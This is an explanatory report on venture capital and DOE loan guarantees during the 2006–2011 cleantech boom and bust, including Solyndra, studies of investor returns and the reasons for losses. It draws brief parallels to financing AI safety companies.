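# The cleantech venture bust, Solyndra and the financing of AI safety companies

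## How venture capital and government loan guarantees work

Investors call clean energy technology, such as solar panels, batteries and biofuels, "cleantech". Venture capital firms put more than $25 billion into cleantech startups between 2006 and 2011 and lost over half of it, according to *Venture Capital and Cleantech* (Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan, 2016). In September 2011 Solyndra, a Californian solar panel maker with a $535 million loan guarantee from the US Department of Energy (DOE), filed for bankruptcy. A House subcommittee had been investigating the loan since that February, according to the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *Consultation on Solyndra Loan Guarantee Was Rushed* (2012).

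Venture capital funds buy shares in young companies, while a loan guarantee is a government's promise to repay a lender if the borrower does not. Solyndra had both kinds of support. *Innovation and Entrepreneurship in Renewable Energy* (Nanda, Younge and Fleming, 2015) puts the amount it raised from shareholders at $970 million. Venture funds now also buy shares in companies that work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety, and a government that wanted more of that work could lend to them.

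### Inside a venture fund

A venture fund is usually a partnership with a ten-year life. Outside investors (the limited partners) supply the money, and the managers (the general partners) choose the companies. In the standard pattern described by Gaddy and colleagues, the managers buy shares in ten to twenty startups over the first five years and spend the next five getting the money back out. To do that they need exits, in which either an established company (the acquirer) buys the startup or the startup sells its shares on the stock market.

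Venture capital funds invest in rounds. A seed round is typically $1 million or less. Series A, the first full round, and the rounds just after it are about $10 million each, and late rounds range from $10 million to $100 million or more. If a company has no exit within three to five years of a major round, the fund will probably write off its stake and refuse to invest more. After an exit, the limited partners first get their capital back, and the general partners then typically keep 20 percent of the proceeds.

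Fund managers expect most of their companies to fail and one or two to pay for the rest. If a fund puts $10 million into each of ten startups, seven might return nothing and two might return only what the fund put in. To double the fund's money, the tenth would have to return $180 million, or 18 times the investment. The general partners would keep $20 million of the $100 million gain. The limited partners would get $180 million for their $100 million, or about 6 percent a year if the money was invested for the full ten years. Funds therefore look for companies that could return ten to a hundred times the investment.

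Such payoffs require large exits, because each later funding round shrinks earlier investors' share of the company. Gaddy and colleagues assumed that Series A investors still own about 12 percent at exit. At that share, the company must sell for about $830 million for a $10 million Series A round to return tenfold.

Real returns are about as lopsided as the made-up ones. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) looked at US startups that raised their first early-stage round between 1985 and 2009. About 55 percent lost money for their investors, while the 6 percent that returned more than five times the money invested produced about half of the total gross return. Many sale prices are secret, so some of these figures rest on guesses, but the result held under a wide range of them. In the best-known case, the venture firm Sequoia Capital paid $12.5 million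 for a stake in Google in 1999 and made 320 times that by 2005.

Even experienced venture capitalists seem to have little ability to predict which of the startups they fund will succeed. Kerr and colleagues studied the records of one large, successful venture firm, whose partners scored every startup at the time of the first investment. The correlation between those scores and the eventual return was 0.1. The data cover only startups that the firm chose to fund, so the partners may still have been good at turning down hopeless ones.

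### Why investors pay in stages

An investor who cannot pick winners at the start can still try to find out cheaply which projects will succeed. Kerr and colleagues illustrate the value of doing this with an imaginary project that costs $110. It has a 1 percent chance of being worth $10,000 and is otherwise worth nothing. Its expected value is $100, $10 less than its cost, so nobody who has to pay the full $110 up front should invest.

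Now suppose that a test exists. One time in ten the test comes out well, and the chance of success then rises to 10 percent. Nine times in ten it comes out badly and the project is dead. (The overall chance is still 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent.) After a good result, the project is worth

0.10 × $10,000 − $110 = $890.

Before the test, being able to continue after a good result and stop after a bad one is worth a tenth of that, or $89, so any test that costs less than $89 is worth running. The technology is as promising as before, but in nine cases out of ten the investor no longer spends the $110. This saves $99 on average and turns an expected loss of $10 into an expected gain of $89.

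Economists call this a real option, meaning the right but not the obligation to invest further. Nanda and colleagues describe venture rounds as a series of these options, since each round pays for information and the fund can abandon the company before the next. The option is worth most when the test is cheap and quick and clearly separates good projects from bad ones. If the test in the example passed half of all projects, and so raised the chance of success only to 2 percent, the option would be worth $45 instead of $89.

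Software does better by this standard than new ways of making power or fuel. *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital* (Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2018) found that as early tests grew cheaper, venture investors shifted toward ideas they could judge quickly and away from complex technologies whose first experiments cost more and reveal less. A new energy technology may work in the laboratory, but investors learn whether it is profitable only from a full-size plant. Nanda and colleagues estimated that reaching that stage can take several hundred million dollars and five to ten years.

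### How a federal loan guarantee works

Banks are also reluctant to finance a first commercial plant, because the technology may fail. A company can then have a product too advanced for research grants but too risky for lenders, a stage known in the field as the valley of death. Congress set up DOE's loan guarantee program in 2005 to help energy projects get through this stage. *DOE Loan Guarantees* (2012), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the program's procedure in detail.

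DOE starts by publicly inviting applications for a type of technology. Most applicants pay a fee and apply in two parts. DOE checks the first part for eligibility, then scores the second on technical and financial grounds and ranks the applicants. The best go on to due diligence, the close examination a lender makes before committing money. Independent engineers and lawyers report on the project. DOE staff rerun the applicant's financial model under more pessimistic assumptions, estimate how much the government could recover after a default, and negotiate terms.

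The proposal then goes to a committee of DOE officials, to the White House budget office, to the Treasury, to a board of senior DOE officials, and finally to the Secretary of Energy. If the Secretary approves and the applicant accepts, DOE makes a conditional commitment to issue the guarantee once the applicant meets a list of conditions. Until then, the Secretary can cancel for any reason.

During this review the budget office also checks the credit subsidy cost, the government's estimate, in present value, of what the guarantee will cost it over the life of the loan. A 1990 law requires someone to provide that sum before the government commits to the guarantee. The subsidy cost averaged about 12.5 percent of the loan for the guarantees DOE had closed by September 2011.

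At closing, lawyers confirm that the applicant has met the conditions, the budget office approves the final subsidy figure, and the parties sign. The lender then begins to pay out the money. If DOE guarantees the whole loan, the lender must be the Federal Financing Bank, a government corporation supervised by the Treasury, so the government is in effect lending its own money. The bank cannot lose money on these loans. As the Treasury Office of Inspector General pointed out, DOE, and ultimately taxpayers, bear any losses.

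DOE has to monitor the borrower for as long as the loan lasts. Its staff authorize payments and write periodic reports on the project's progress and the borrower's ability to repay. GAO found in 2014 that DOE staff had failed to write dozens of these reports, mostly in 2011.

If the borrower misses a payment and does not make it up in time, the lender can demand its money from DOE. The current federal rules, in eCFR's *Loan Guarantees for Clean Energy Projects* (2023), then require DOE to pay within 60 days. DOE takes over the lender's claim and can seize and sell the borrower's collateral. The rules cap the guaranteed loan at 80 percent of a project's cost, so the owners must risk some of their own money. The rules also exclude research, development and demonstration projects.

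Of the 460 applications DOE had received by September 30, 2011, it had rejected 241, applicants had withdrawn 113, and 30 had closed, for a total of $15.1 billion. The median time from application to closing was 660 days. Seven private lenders told GAO that DOE's review procedure was generally at least as strict as their own, but GAO found that DOE did not follow it at least once in 11 of the 13 cases it checked. Solyndra was not among the 13 because it had applied in the first round, in 2006, when DOE used a substantially different process.

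### Sections 1703 and 1705

Section 1703, part of the Energy Policy Act of 2005, covers projects that cut air pollution or greenhouse gas emissions and use new or significantly improved technology. Congress authorized about $34 billion in loan guarantees under the section but at first provided nothing for the credit subsidy cost, so each applicant had to pay its own. This worked against the program's purpose, because riskier projects faced larger charges, which could cancel out the benefit of a cheaper loan, as the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy Loan Programs* (2020) noted. DOE closed no Section 1703 guarantee before October 2011, even though Congress added $170 million for some applicants' subsidy costs in April 2011. By the end of 2020, only the Vogtle nuclear plant in Georgia had received guarantees under the section.

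Section 1705, added by the stimulus law of February 2009, opened the program to renewable energy projects, factories that make their components, power lines, and advanced biofuels. The technology no longer had to be new, but U.S. Congress' *Renewable Energy and Electric Power Transmission Loan Guarantee Program* (2009) required construction to begin by September 30, 2011.

This time the government paid the credit subsidy cost. Congress first provided nearly $6 billion, then moved $2 billion to a car trade-in program and took back another $1.5 billion. DOE estimated that the remaining $2.5 billion was enough for about $18 billion of loans. All 30 guarantees that closed by the deadline were made under Section 1705, and Solyndra's was the first. Half of the 30 went to projects that had originally applied under Section 1703. DOE closed 13 of the 30 in September 2011, the last month allowed.

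### What shareholders and lenders can gain

Suppose a company owes its lender an amount D, interest included, and sells for V. The lender gets V or D, whichever is smaller. The shareholders get V − D, or nothing if the company sells for less than it owes. With a debt of $500 million, the outcomes look like this:

| Company sells for | Lender gets | Shareholders get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $100 million | $100 million | nothing |
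| $500 million | $500 million | nothing |
| $1 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| $10 billion | $500 million | $9.5 billion |

If the shareholders had also put in $500 million, in the last row they would get back 19 times their money, while the lender would get its loan back with interest. A guarantor takes the lender's position after paying it off, and federal rules require DOE to give the borrower any surplus from selling a failed borrower's assets. On Federal Financing Bank loans, the government earns the difference between the borrower's interest rate and the Treasury's own, plus DOE's fees.

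A portfolio that suits a venture fund would therefore ruin a lender. If a lender put $10 million into each of the ten startups in the earlier example and recovered nothing from the seven failures, it would have to collect about $33 million on each of the other three loans just to break even. Private lenders avoid this by not lending to companies that may well fail. DOE could not, because Congress had asked it to help with risks that private lenders would not take. The credit subsidy is an allowance for the expected losses. A subsidy of 12.5 percent means that the government expects from the outset to lose roughly one dollar in eight. A default therefore does not prove that the program has gone wrong, and judging the program fairly requires comparing the losses on all the loans with the allowance.

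### AI safety companies

An AI safety company is one whose main product is meant to reduce harm from AI systems. The term excludes large developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which do safety research but earn their revenue from AI models.

Some of these companies sell security, protecting AI systems against attacks, leaks and misuse. Lakera, which started in Zurich, built software that screens the text going into and out of a language model and blocks attempts to hijack the model. Customers can test a filter like this on their own systems, so investors can learn fairly early whether it works and whether anyone wants it.

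Others sell evaluation or alignment research (alignment means getting AI systems to do what people intend), or tools based on it. Goodfire, in San Francisco, works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network as it produces an answer. Early experiments at these companies are harder for investors to interpret, because a good scientific result may be weak evidence of whether customers will pay.

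In secure hardware, Lucid Computing works on ways to verify where an AI chip is, which matters to governments that restrict chip exports. A company trying to make its own secure chips would be more like the cleantech startups, since it would have to pay for design and manufacture before it knew whether the product worked.

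## What cleantech investors put in and got back, 2006 to 2011

Energy prices rose steeply before and during the cleantech boom. US gasoline prices roughly quadrupled between 1998 and 2008, and more expensive natural gas raised electricity prices 38 percent between 2002 and 2008. Goldman Sachs forecast oil at $200 a barrel. Gaddy and colleagues list these prices first among the reasons venture capitalists expected clean energy to grow fast.

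Governments were also subsidizing clean energy. Congress passed tax credits for solar, wind and other renewable power in 2005, and Germany offered generous incentives throughout the 2000s. From 2009 to 2011 the US stimulus law added more than $100 billion in grants, loans and tax incentives.

Investors had also seen successful exits. Three solar companies, Q-Cells, SunPower and Suntech, went public in late 2005 at valuations above $100 million, and First Solar followed in late 2006 with a billion-dollar offering. The World Resources Institute, in *North American Venture Capital Flows into Clean Technology Companies*, named easier exits as one reason for the new interest.

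The best-known enthusiast was John Doerr of the venture firm Kleiner Perkins, an early investor in Google and Amazon. In *Salvation (and profit) in greentech*, a TED talk in March 2007, he called green technology "bigger than the Internet" and said Kleiner was investing $200 million in it. The firm later set up a further $500 million green fund, according to The Optimist Daily. Doerr did not expect markets to be enough on their own. He had lobbied Californian legislators for a cap on greenhouse gas emissions, and he told the TED audience that "policy is paramount".

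### The rise and fall of investment

Estimates of yearly cleantech investment differ because they cover different countries and companies. Gaddy and colleagues estimated $1.75 billion for 2006, more than $5 billion for 2008 and $2 billion for 2013. The research firm Cleantech Group also counted deals in Europe, Israel, China and India. Ethical Markets' *Strong M&A and IPO activity in Asia* gives its totals as $4.5 billion for 2006, $8.5 billion for 2008 and $5.6 billion for 2009.

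Funding for new companies fell much faster than the total. Investors put $123 million into the first rounds of 16 companies in 2006 and nearly $1 billion into those of more than 100 companies in 2008, according to Clean Energy Trust's *Silicon Valley Cleantech Don't Mix*, Gaddy's summary of the research. In 2009 fewer than 30 companies raised a first round, and the number stayed near that level afterwards. Total investment was still $4.6 billion in 2011 and fell to $3.3 billion in 2012, according to figures from the accounting firm PwC in CleanTech Alliance's *The Reports of Cleantech's Death Are Greatly Exaggerated* (2013). For about three years, venture firms seem to have kept funding companies they had already backed while adding few new ones.

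### How Gaddy and colleagues measured returns

Gaddy and colleagues studied the boom from the perspective of Series A investors. They used Crunchbase, a public database of companies, to find cleantech startups that had raised a Series A round between 2006 and 2011, filled some gaps from news articles and regulatory filings, and followed each company to the end of 2014. They did the same for software and medical technology companies, which had raised similar amounts at similar ages.

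A company counted as a failure if its Series A investors got back less than they had put in. This is a lenient test, since a venture fund whose successes only returned their capital would lose money overall. Many companies do not publish their sale price, and most had not been sold at all, so the researchers needed rules for what each company was worth:

| What had happened to the company | Value in the study |
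| --- | --- |
| It went public | Market value at the offer price |
| Another company bought it at a known price | The price |
| Another company bought it at a secret price | Just enough for Series A investors to break even |
| It closed or went bankrupt | Zero |
| It had no exit and no new funding for three years | Zero |
| It had no exit but had raised money in the past three years | Left out |

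The return estimates assume a 12 percent stake for every exit with a known value. Investors in a $10 million Series A round therefore break even at a sale price of about $83 million, because 12 percent of that is $10 million.

The study also reports the internal rate of return, which takes account of how long investors wait. If an investment pays out only once, this is

(amount returned ÷ amount invested)^(1/years) − 1.

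For the $10 million round, the results would be:

| Sale price | Series A investors get | Multiple of investment | Return a year if sold after 5 years | Return a year if sold after 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 million | $6 million | 0.6 | −10% | −5% |
| $83 million | $10 million | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| $200 million | $24 million | 2.4 | 19% | 9% |
| $833 million | $100 million | 10 | 58% | 26% |

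The 12 percent is an estimate based on companies that had disclosed their ownership. Gaddy and colleagues used an error range of 8 to 16 percent. The break-even price in the example rises to $125 million at 8 percent and falls to about $63 million at 16 percent.

### Results by year

Two of the ten cleantech deals in the 2006 sample returned the investors' capital, a failure rate of 80 percent. That was within the normal range, since Gaddy and colleagues say venture capitalists typically expect 80 to 90 percent of early-round investments to fail. But more than 90 percent of the cleantech companies funded after 2007 failed, and from 2008 onward a smaller share of cleantech companies broke even than of companies in either of the other sectors. Cleantech's annual returns were also much lower, except in 2010.

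Cleantech companies that raised their Series A round in 2010 returned 45 percent a year, almost entirely because of Nest Labs. Nest made a thermostat that adjusts a home's temperature automatically to save energy, and Google bought the company for $3.2 billion in 2014. If Nest were classed as a software company, the return for the 2010 cleantech group would have been minus 23 percent.

Varun Sivaram, one of the researchers, called that reclassification reasonable in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why the Silicon Valley Model Failed Cleantech*. It is a harsh test, though, because most venture portfolios look poor without their biggest success. The larger worry for investors was that the other cleantech companies of 2010 together lost money, so anyone who had missed Nest had little chance of making up for it with the others.

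Gaddy and colleagues also asked how an investor with perfect foresight would have done. The ten software companies with the largest exits returned 11.6 times the Series A money, compared with 8.6 times for the top ten in cleantech and 4.2 times for the top ten in medical. But the medical exits were larger in dollars, and a fund's managers would have earned 20 percent less from the cleantech portfolio than from the medical one. Average Series A returns were unimpressive in all three sectors.

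### Results by type of company

The cleantech average conceals one profitable group and four that lost most of the money:

| Type of company | Examples | Returned per dollar of Series A money |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software, including devices that depend on it | Nest, Opower | About $3.50 |
| Finance and deployment of proven technology | Developers of solar farms | 25 cents |
| Other services | Waste processing, efficiency consulting | 20 cents |
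| New materials, chemicals or processes | Nanosolar, Solyndra, Miasole | About 17 cents |
| New combinations of existing hardware | Better Place | 5 cents |

Companies working on new materials and processes lost the most in total, more than $600 million of Series A money. Hardware companies lost $500 million. In the 2017 journal version, Gaddy and colleagues grouped these two types as "deep technology" and found that they had taken the most capital and returned the least.

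Better Place raised nearly $1 billion to build electric cars and a network of charging stations, then went bankrupt. The parts already existed, but investors had to pay for a lot of equipment before learning whether drivers wanted the service.

KiOR, which had invented a catalyst for turning waste plant matter into a substitute for gasoline and diesel, went public in 2011 and filed for bankruptcy in 2014. The study values companies at the offer price on the day they go public, so later collapses like this one do not lower the returns it reports. Amyris, which Doerr had presented at TED as a future maker of better biofuels, sold its first shares at more than $17, and by 2016 they were trading at less than a tenth of that. Gaddy and colleagues therefore warned that their biofuel results might be too favorable. Venture investors who sold in time made real gains, and the people who bought their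 shares took the losses.

### How reliable the figures are

About 90 percent of the companies in the data had neither exited nor closed by the end of 2014. For most of them, the result depends on the study's rule that a company is worth nothing if it has gone three years without an exit or new funding. Gaddy and colleagues defend the rule on the grounds that more than 80 percent of companies that exit or raise another round do so within three years of their last round. The rest take longer, and the study would have counted some of them as total losses.

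This rule may be harder on cleantech than on software. CTVC's *Exiting Cleantech to Climate Tech* (2023) analyzed 289 exits by climate companies since 2020 and found a median of nine years from founding to exit, and about eleven years for hardware companies. The comparison is loose because few of these companies were typical venture-backed startups. But a solar company that raised its Series A round in 2010 had at most five years to succeed before the earlier study ended.

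Other rules made the results look better. When a company was sold for an undisclosed price, the study counted its investors as breaking even, although companies usually announce lucrative sales and an undisclosed price is often a poor one.

The sample is also small. Only about 23 percent of the companies in the three sectors had disclosed a Series A round. The study includes only ten cleantech deals from 2006, so one more success would have cut that year's failure rate from 80 to 70 percent. The results for single years are therefore much weaker evidence than the pattern across all six years.

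The 2006 start date also left out Tesla, the most successful electric car company of the period. Tesla raised $7.5 million in its Series A round in 2004 and went public in 2010 at a value of $1.6 billion. A 12 percent stake was then worth $192 million, about 26 times the $7.5 million raised. Elon Musk, who had supplied $6.5 million of the Series A, owned 13.8 percent of the company, worth 34 times that amount.

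Including Tesla would have improved the cleantech figures, but not enough to make them good. The gain of about $185 million is a sixth of the $1.1 billion that Series A investors lost on materials and hardware companies. A ten-year fund that invested in 2004 would normally have had to part with its Tesla shares by about 2014, long before most of the rise that made Tesla one of the most valuable companies in the world. Some investors nevertheless cite Tesla's share price as proof that the first cleantech wave paid off.

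The study's best-known figure, a loss of more than half of $25 billion, has less support than its comparison between sectors. The $25 billion includes all rounds of venture funding, but the researchers measured returns only for Series A investors, who supplied about a fifth of the money in 2008. The $1.1 billion in losses on materials and hardware is less than a tenth of the $12.5 billion that figure implies, and the method appendix has no calculation for later rounds. The total could still be right if later investors did as badly as Series A investors, but the funds' own data suggest that later investors did better.

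### What the funds' own accounts show

The investment adviser Cambridge Associates collects the accounts of venture and private equity funds. It can therefore see what a fund paid for each company and what it got back, even when the sale price was secret. Its latest figures, in Cambridge Associates' *Clean Tech Company Performance Statistics* (2026), run to the end of 2025. For companies that the funds first backed between 2005 and 2009, they are:

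| Group | Invested | Value per dollar invested | Return a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All cleantech | $19.8 billion | $1.20 | 3.7% |
| Early-stage investments | $6.2 billion | $0.70 | −3.2% |
| Late-stage investments | $13.5 billion | $1.40 | 8.6% |
| Renewable power manufacturing, including biofuels | $5.5 billion | $0.60 | −9.0% |
| Development of renewable power projects | $6.2 billion | $1.20 | 4.0% |
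| Energy optimization, such as efficiency, storage and electric transport | $4.3 billion | $2.10 | 14.8% |
| Water, waste, farming and other resources | $3.8 billion | $1.10 | 1.7% |

The last four rows divide the same $19.8 billion by type of business. On these figures, investors as a whole made a small gain rather than losing half their money, though fund fees would have taken most of that gain. Cambridge Associates puts the usual gap between returns before and after fees at about 3.2 percentage points, which would leave roughly half a percent a year.

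These results cover a different set of deals from the study by Gaddy and colleagues, so they do not refute it. They include private equity and infrastructure funds, which bought into established companies and wind and solar projects with more predictable income. In the early-stage row, the closest match to the study's Series A investors, the funds lost about 30 cents on the dollar. Manufacturing did worse, as in the study, and energy optimization was clearly profitable.

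The sample probably makes the sector's returns look somewhat better than they were. Cambridge Associates' *Fact Sheet* (2017) estimates that the firm's data covered only 20 to 40 percent of private cleantech investment, mainly by funds good enough to attract large institutions. The two sources suggest that early-stage investors lost between a third and most of their money, while later investors in less risky businesses did tolerably well.

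Even during the bust, some people disputed that cleantech investments had been a total loss. Cambridge Associates' first cleantech figures showed that investments made since 2000 had returned 6.6 percent a year before fees and about 2.2 percent after them. Primack (2013), in *Just how bad were clean-tech investments?*, judged this far from spectacular but "not the black hole that many have made clean-tech out to be". However, many of the companies had not yet been sold, so these returns depended partly on the funds' own estimates of the companies' value. By September 2016, the return before fees had fallen to 3.9 percent a year, and early-stage investments were losing 1 percent a year.

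### Large successes were rare

*The Role of Venture Capital and Governments in Clean Energy* (van den Heuvel and Popp, 2022) also uses Crunchbase data, with several more years of it, and covers US companies founded between 2000 and 2020. It found that 1.6 percent of Series A investments in clean energy returned at least ten times the money, compared with 2.1 percent in information technology and 2.6 percent in biotechnology.

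Those shares are fairly close, but the largest successes were all in other sectors. The best clean energy company, Opower, returned 56 times the Series A money with software that helps utilities persuade customers to use less power. In information technology, 36 companies returned more than 100 times, including Facebook at 832 times. This difference in the largest returns could matter more to a venture fund than the failure rate.

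Van den Heuvel and Popp also lacked some sale prices. In one group of clean energy startups that they examined closely, ten had been acquired, and they knew the price of only two. They assumed that undisclosed sales had returned less than five times the investment, which is plausible but hard to check.

Their newer data also weaken the case for cleantech software. Digital energy companies that raised Series A money up to 2013 were about as likely to exit as other technology startups. For those funded after 2014, the exit rate fell to the low rate of other clean energy companies. The $3.50 per dollar that Gaddy and colleagues found may depend heavily on Nest and Opower and on when they were sold.

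### Investors' replies

By 2010 some of Kleiner's own backers had lost patience with its green investments. A longtime investor in its funds, relieved that it was returning to information technology, told Fortune that the partners "have stopped drinking the Kool-Aid" (*Kleiner Perkins gets its digital groove back*, 2010). Fortune's *Kleiner trial suggests that cleantech wasn't the real problem* (2015) reported that Kleiner had turned down an early chance to invest in Twitter, and that many observers blamed its focus on green technology for the mobile and social media companies it missed.

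Doerr has since defended the overall result. In *Transcript* (Ritholtz, 2021), an interview, he said that Kleiner had put about $1 billion into some 70 climate ventures and most had failed. Kleiner had also backed the luxury electric car maker Fisker instead of Tesla. But Doerr said the survivors, including Nest, the solar equipment maker Enphase and the food company Beyond Meat, were by then worth some $3 billion. Bloomberg's *Investor John Doerr* (2022) reported that he repeated the figure at a conference in 2022 and added that it was "not as great as WhatsApp".

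If the money went in around 2008 on average, tripling it by 2022 is a return of about 8 percent a year. That is respectable for a portfolio of mostly failed companies, but modest for such risky investments. The figure also depends on stock prices long after the companies went public, so Kleiner's outside investors would have earned that much only if they had kept their shares.

Other investors accepted that the boom had gone badly but disagreed with the conclusions people drew from it. Jigar Shah, the founder of the solar company SunEdison, replied to the study on the Unreasonable Group's website. He agreed that venture capital was wrong for breakthrough energy technology, but saw good opportunities in products that made existing solar and wind projects more profitable. His example was NextTracker, whose equipment turns solar panels toward the sun. SJF Ventures invested in the company in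 December 2014, and the manufacturer Flex bought it ten months later for $330 million.

In 2019, ImpactAlpha quoted Dave Kirkpatrick of SJF arguing that the press had been wrong to conclude that "cleantech VC failed". By then Cambridge Associates was reporting much better returns on cleantech investments made between 2014 and 2017. Matthew Nordan, who ran a climate fund, was more cautious because most of those gains existed only on paper.

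Later figures partly support Kirkpatrick. By the end of 2025, cleantech investments first made between 2015 and 2019 were worth twice what investors had paid, and funds had received $1.30 in cash for every dollar invested. But most of the money invested had gone into developing renewable power projects. Early-stage investments from those years were worth $1.50 on paper for every dollar invested and had returned only 80 cents in cash.

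## Capital cost, missing acquirers or weak demand: what explains the losses

Several studies from the years around the bust argued that cleantech investors lost money because clean energy was a poor fit for venture capital. The technology took too long to prove and cost too much to build, the products sold in commodity markets (where buyers choose by price), and few large companies wanted to buy the startups. Van den Heuvel and Popp replied in 2022 that the main problem was weak demand. The difference matters to anyone who wants to fund such companies again, because investors with more money and patience could have coped with slow development and costly factories, but not with a lack of customers.

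### Slow proof and costly factories

Gaddy and colleagues give four reasons companies based on new science were a bad match for venture funds. Making the science work took longer than the three to five years investors prefer to wait. Companies often raised hundreds of millions of dollars for factories while still developing the technology. Thin profit margins left little money for research. The likely acquirers, utilities and industrial companies, avoided risky startups and would not pay extra for future growth. Investors therefore spent roughly ten times as much as they would have on a software company before learning whether the idea worked.

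Venture firms normally expect a company to need $40 million to $50 million before a successful exit, according to Nanda and colleagues. A company that needs more dilutes its early investors. Suppose investors put $50 million into a company, own all of it in proportion to what they invested, and sell it for $500 million. A fund that invested $10 million gets $100 million. If the company needs $100 million and sells for the same price, the fund's $10 million returns only $50 million. The fund could keep its share by investing $20 million, but then it could back only half as many companies, and venture funds depend on having many chances at a large success.

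This account is hard to reconcile with Gaddy and colleagues' own finding that cleantech startups raised about as much in each round as software and medical startups. So either the extra cost of energy technology fell mostly on the minority of companies that got as far as building factories, or the other companies needed more money but never raised it.

Selling a commodity made the cost harder to recover. A household cannot tell solar electricity from coal electricity, so a new producer has to be cheaper, and the price it has to beat can change quickly. Nanda and colleagues describe biofuel startups that could make fuel for $80 to $90 a barrel. These startups were competitive while oil cost more than $100 a barrel, but most went bust when the recession brought the oil price down. Subsidies added another risk, because governments could change them in less time than a company needed to build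 and test its first plant.

Kenney and Hargadon (2018), in *Venture Capital and Clean Technology*, give a different structural explanation, that a successful cleantech startup created few openings for others. Personal computer makers needed disk drives, software and networking equipment, and venture capitalists could back a new company in each of these markets. Electric cars created far fewer such openings. The battery startup A123 Systems won a contract with Fisker, but Tesla bought its cells from Panasonic, an established manufacturer. "Cleantech" also covered businesses with little in common, so a breakthrough in one seldom helped the rest. Kenney and Hargadon cite one count that spread them over 194 official industry categories.

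### How trouble in a late round stops the first

Financing risk is the danger that a startup may fail to raise money later even if its technology works. It can deter even the first investor. Suppose a startup needs two rounds. The first costs $10 million and has a 20 percent chance of showing that a new process works. The second costs $200 million and pays for a full-size plant, which has a 50 percent chance of making the company worth $600 million and otherwise leaves it worth nothing.

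An investor can value the first round by starting from the end. After a good first round, the second is worth

0.5 × $600 million − $200 million = $100 million.

The first round is therefore worth 0.2 × $100 million − $10 million, or $10 million, and both rounds are good investments.

But the plant is too expensive for most venture funds and too risky for banks. Let p be the chance that the startup finds the $200 million after a good first round, and suppose that it is worthless otherwise. The first round is now worth

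0.2 × p × $100 million − $10 million.

The first investor's expected profit is negative whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.3, the investor expects to lose $4 million and should turn the startup down, even though its technology is as good as before. Each additional round the startup needs makes the investment worse. If it needs two more rounds and has a 70 percent chance of raising each, its chance of raising both is only 49 percent.

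Nanda and colleagues argue that this reasoning caused the financing of renewable energy to collapse from the last round back to the first. The reasoning can also be self-fulfilling, because investors who see others withdraw have reason to lower their own estimate of p.

An acquirer can solve the problem. If a large company will pay $80 million for the startup as soon as the first round succeeds, the first investor expects a profit of 0.2 × $80 million − $10 million, or $6 million, whatever the value of p. The acquirer also gains, because it can pay for the plant itself and has bought a project worth $100 million for $80 million.

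### Why drug startups find buyers

Many drug startups get offers of this kind. Developing a drug costs far more than a venture fund can afford, but pharmaceutical companies buy startups whose drugs have passed important tests but are still years from approval. The US Food and Drug Administration sets out what evidence a drug needs at each stage, so buyers and investors can agree on how far a startup has come, and investors can plan their spending around the next test. Drug startups can also go public early, because stock market investors expect pharmaceutical companies to compete for the good ones.

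According to Nanda and colleagues, this arrangement took 15 to 20 years to develop. Even with it, average venture returns in biotechnology are low, and most venture firms have left the field to a few specialists.

Biotechnology and communications networking both lacked acquirers at first but later gained them. In *Venture Capital Investment in the Clean Energy Sector*, Ghosh and Nanda (2010) doubted that energy would do the same without government help. Oil and power companies sell a commodity, so their customers do not press them to adopt new technology. Regulation and market structure also protect them, so they have little fear of startups. Shell's announcement in 2009 that it would stop investing in wind and solar, and BP's exit from the solar business in 2011, partly support this argument.

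Large companies did their own research. Nanda and colleagues collected 22,869 US renewable energy patents filed from 1980 to 2009. Established companies held 14,340 of them and venture-backed startups held 949. But the startups' patents were more likely to be among the most cited in their field, while established companies more often built on their own earlier patents. The companies that could have bought the startups seem to have preferred to improve their existing technology in small steps.

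The direct evidence on acquisitions is weaker than the theory. Gaddy and colleagues found that acquirers bought fewer than 4 percent of cleantech companies on favorable terms, compared with 6 percent of medical startups. A gap of about two percentage points cannot explain much of the losses by itself. Van den Heuvel and Popp's figures suggest that the lack of stock market listings mattered more. In biotechnology, startups with Series A money were 17 percentage points more likely to go public than startups without it, while in non-digital clean energy there was no such advantage. The advantage in being acquired was similar in the two sectors, at 14 points in biotechnology and 11 in clean energy. If Nanda and colleagues are right that the prospect of a purchase makes early stock market listings possible, a lack of acquirers could still explain the difference in listings, but these figures cannot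 establish that.

### A test using cheaper energy companies

Van den Heuvel and Popp tried to separate the possible causes with their data on 149,358 US startups in clean energy, electric vehicles, information technology and biotechnology. They began with capital cost. Some energy startups are largely digital, such as those that make smart sensors or battery management software. If expensive factories were the main problem, these companies should have done better than the rest.

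The digital companies did need less money. The researchers measured what companies raised between their Series A round and their exit, in 2020 dollars:

| Type of company | Average raised after Series A | Companies in the average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital energy | $49.6 million | 46 |
| Information technology | $50.1 million | 3,446 |
| Biotechnology | $80.4 million | 707 |
| Other clean energy | $94.2 million | 78 |
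| Electric vehicles | $216.1 million | 9 |

Yet the digital companies' early lead in exits disappeared among those funded after 2014, and investors lost interest too. About 25 percent of the digital energy startups founded in 2011 raised a Series A round, compared with little more than 5 percent of those founded in 2016 and 2017. Biotechnology and electric vehicles, which need a lot of capital, continued to attract investors.

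These results are evidence against capital cost as a complete explanation. They are weaker evidence about the other structural problems, because a company that sells software to utilities still has slow customers and few potential acquirers. The later startups also had less time to succeed. The researchers downloaded their data in May 2021, when a company founded in 2017 was about four years old. Startups took three years on average to raise a Series A round. The same time limit applied to companies in other sectors, but energy companies may need longer.

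### The "VC premium"

A second test asked whether venture capitalists were overlooking good energy companies because they had too little money for the sector. If so, the few companies that did get money should have been the very best, and should have outperformed the companies without it by an unusually wide margin. Van den Heuvel and Popp call this margin the VC premium. They measure it as the difference in the chance of an exit between startups that raised a Series A round and startups in the same sector that did not, after adjusting for founding year and state:

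| Type of startup | Premium if founded 2003–2009 | Premium if founded 2010–2016 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information technology | 42 points | 36 points |
| Biotechnology | 21 points | 36 points |
| Digital energy | 44 points | 12 points (not significant) |
| Other clean energy | 11 points | 3 points (not significant) |
| Electric vehicles | 25 points (not significant) | 23 points (not significant) |

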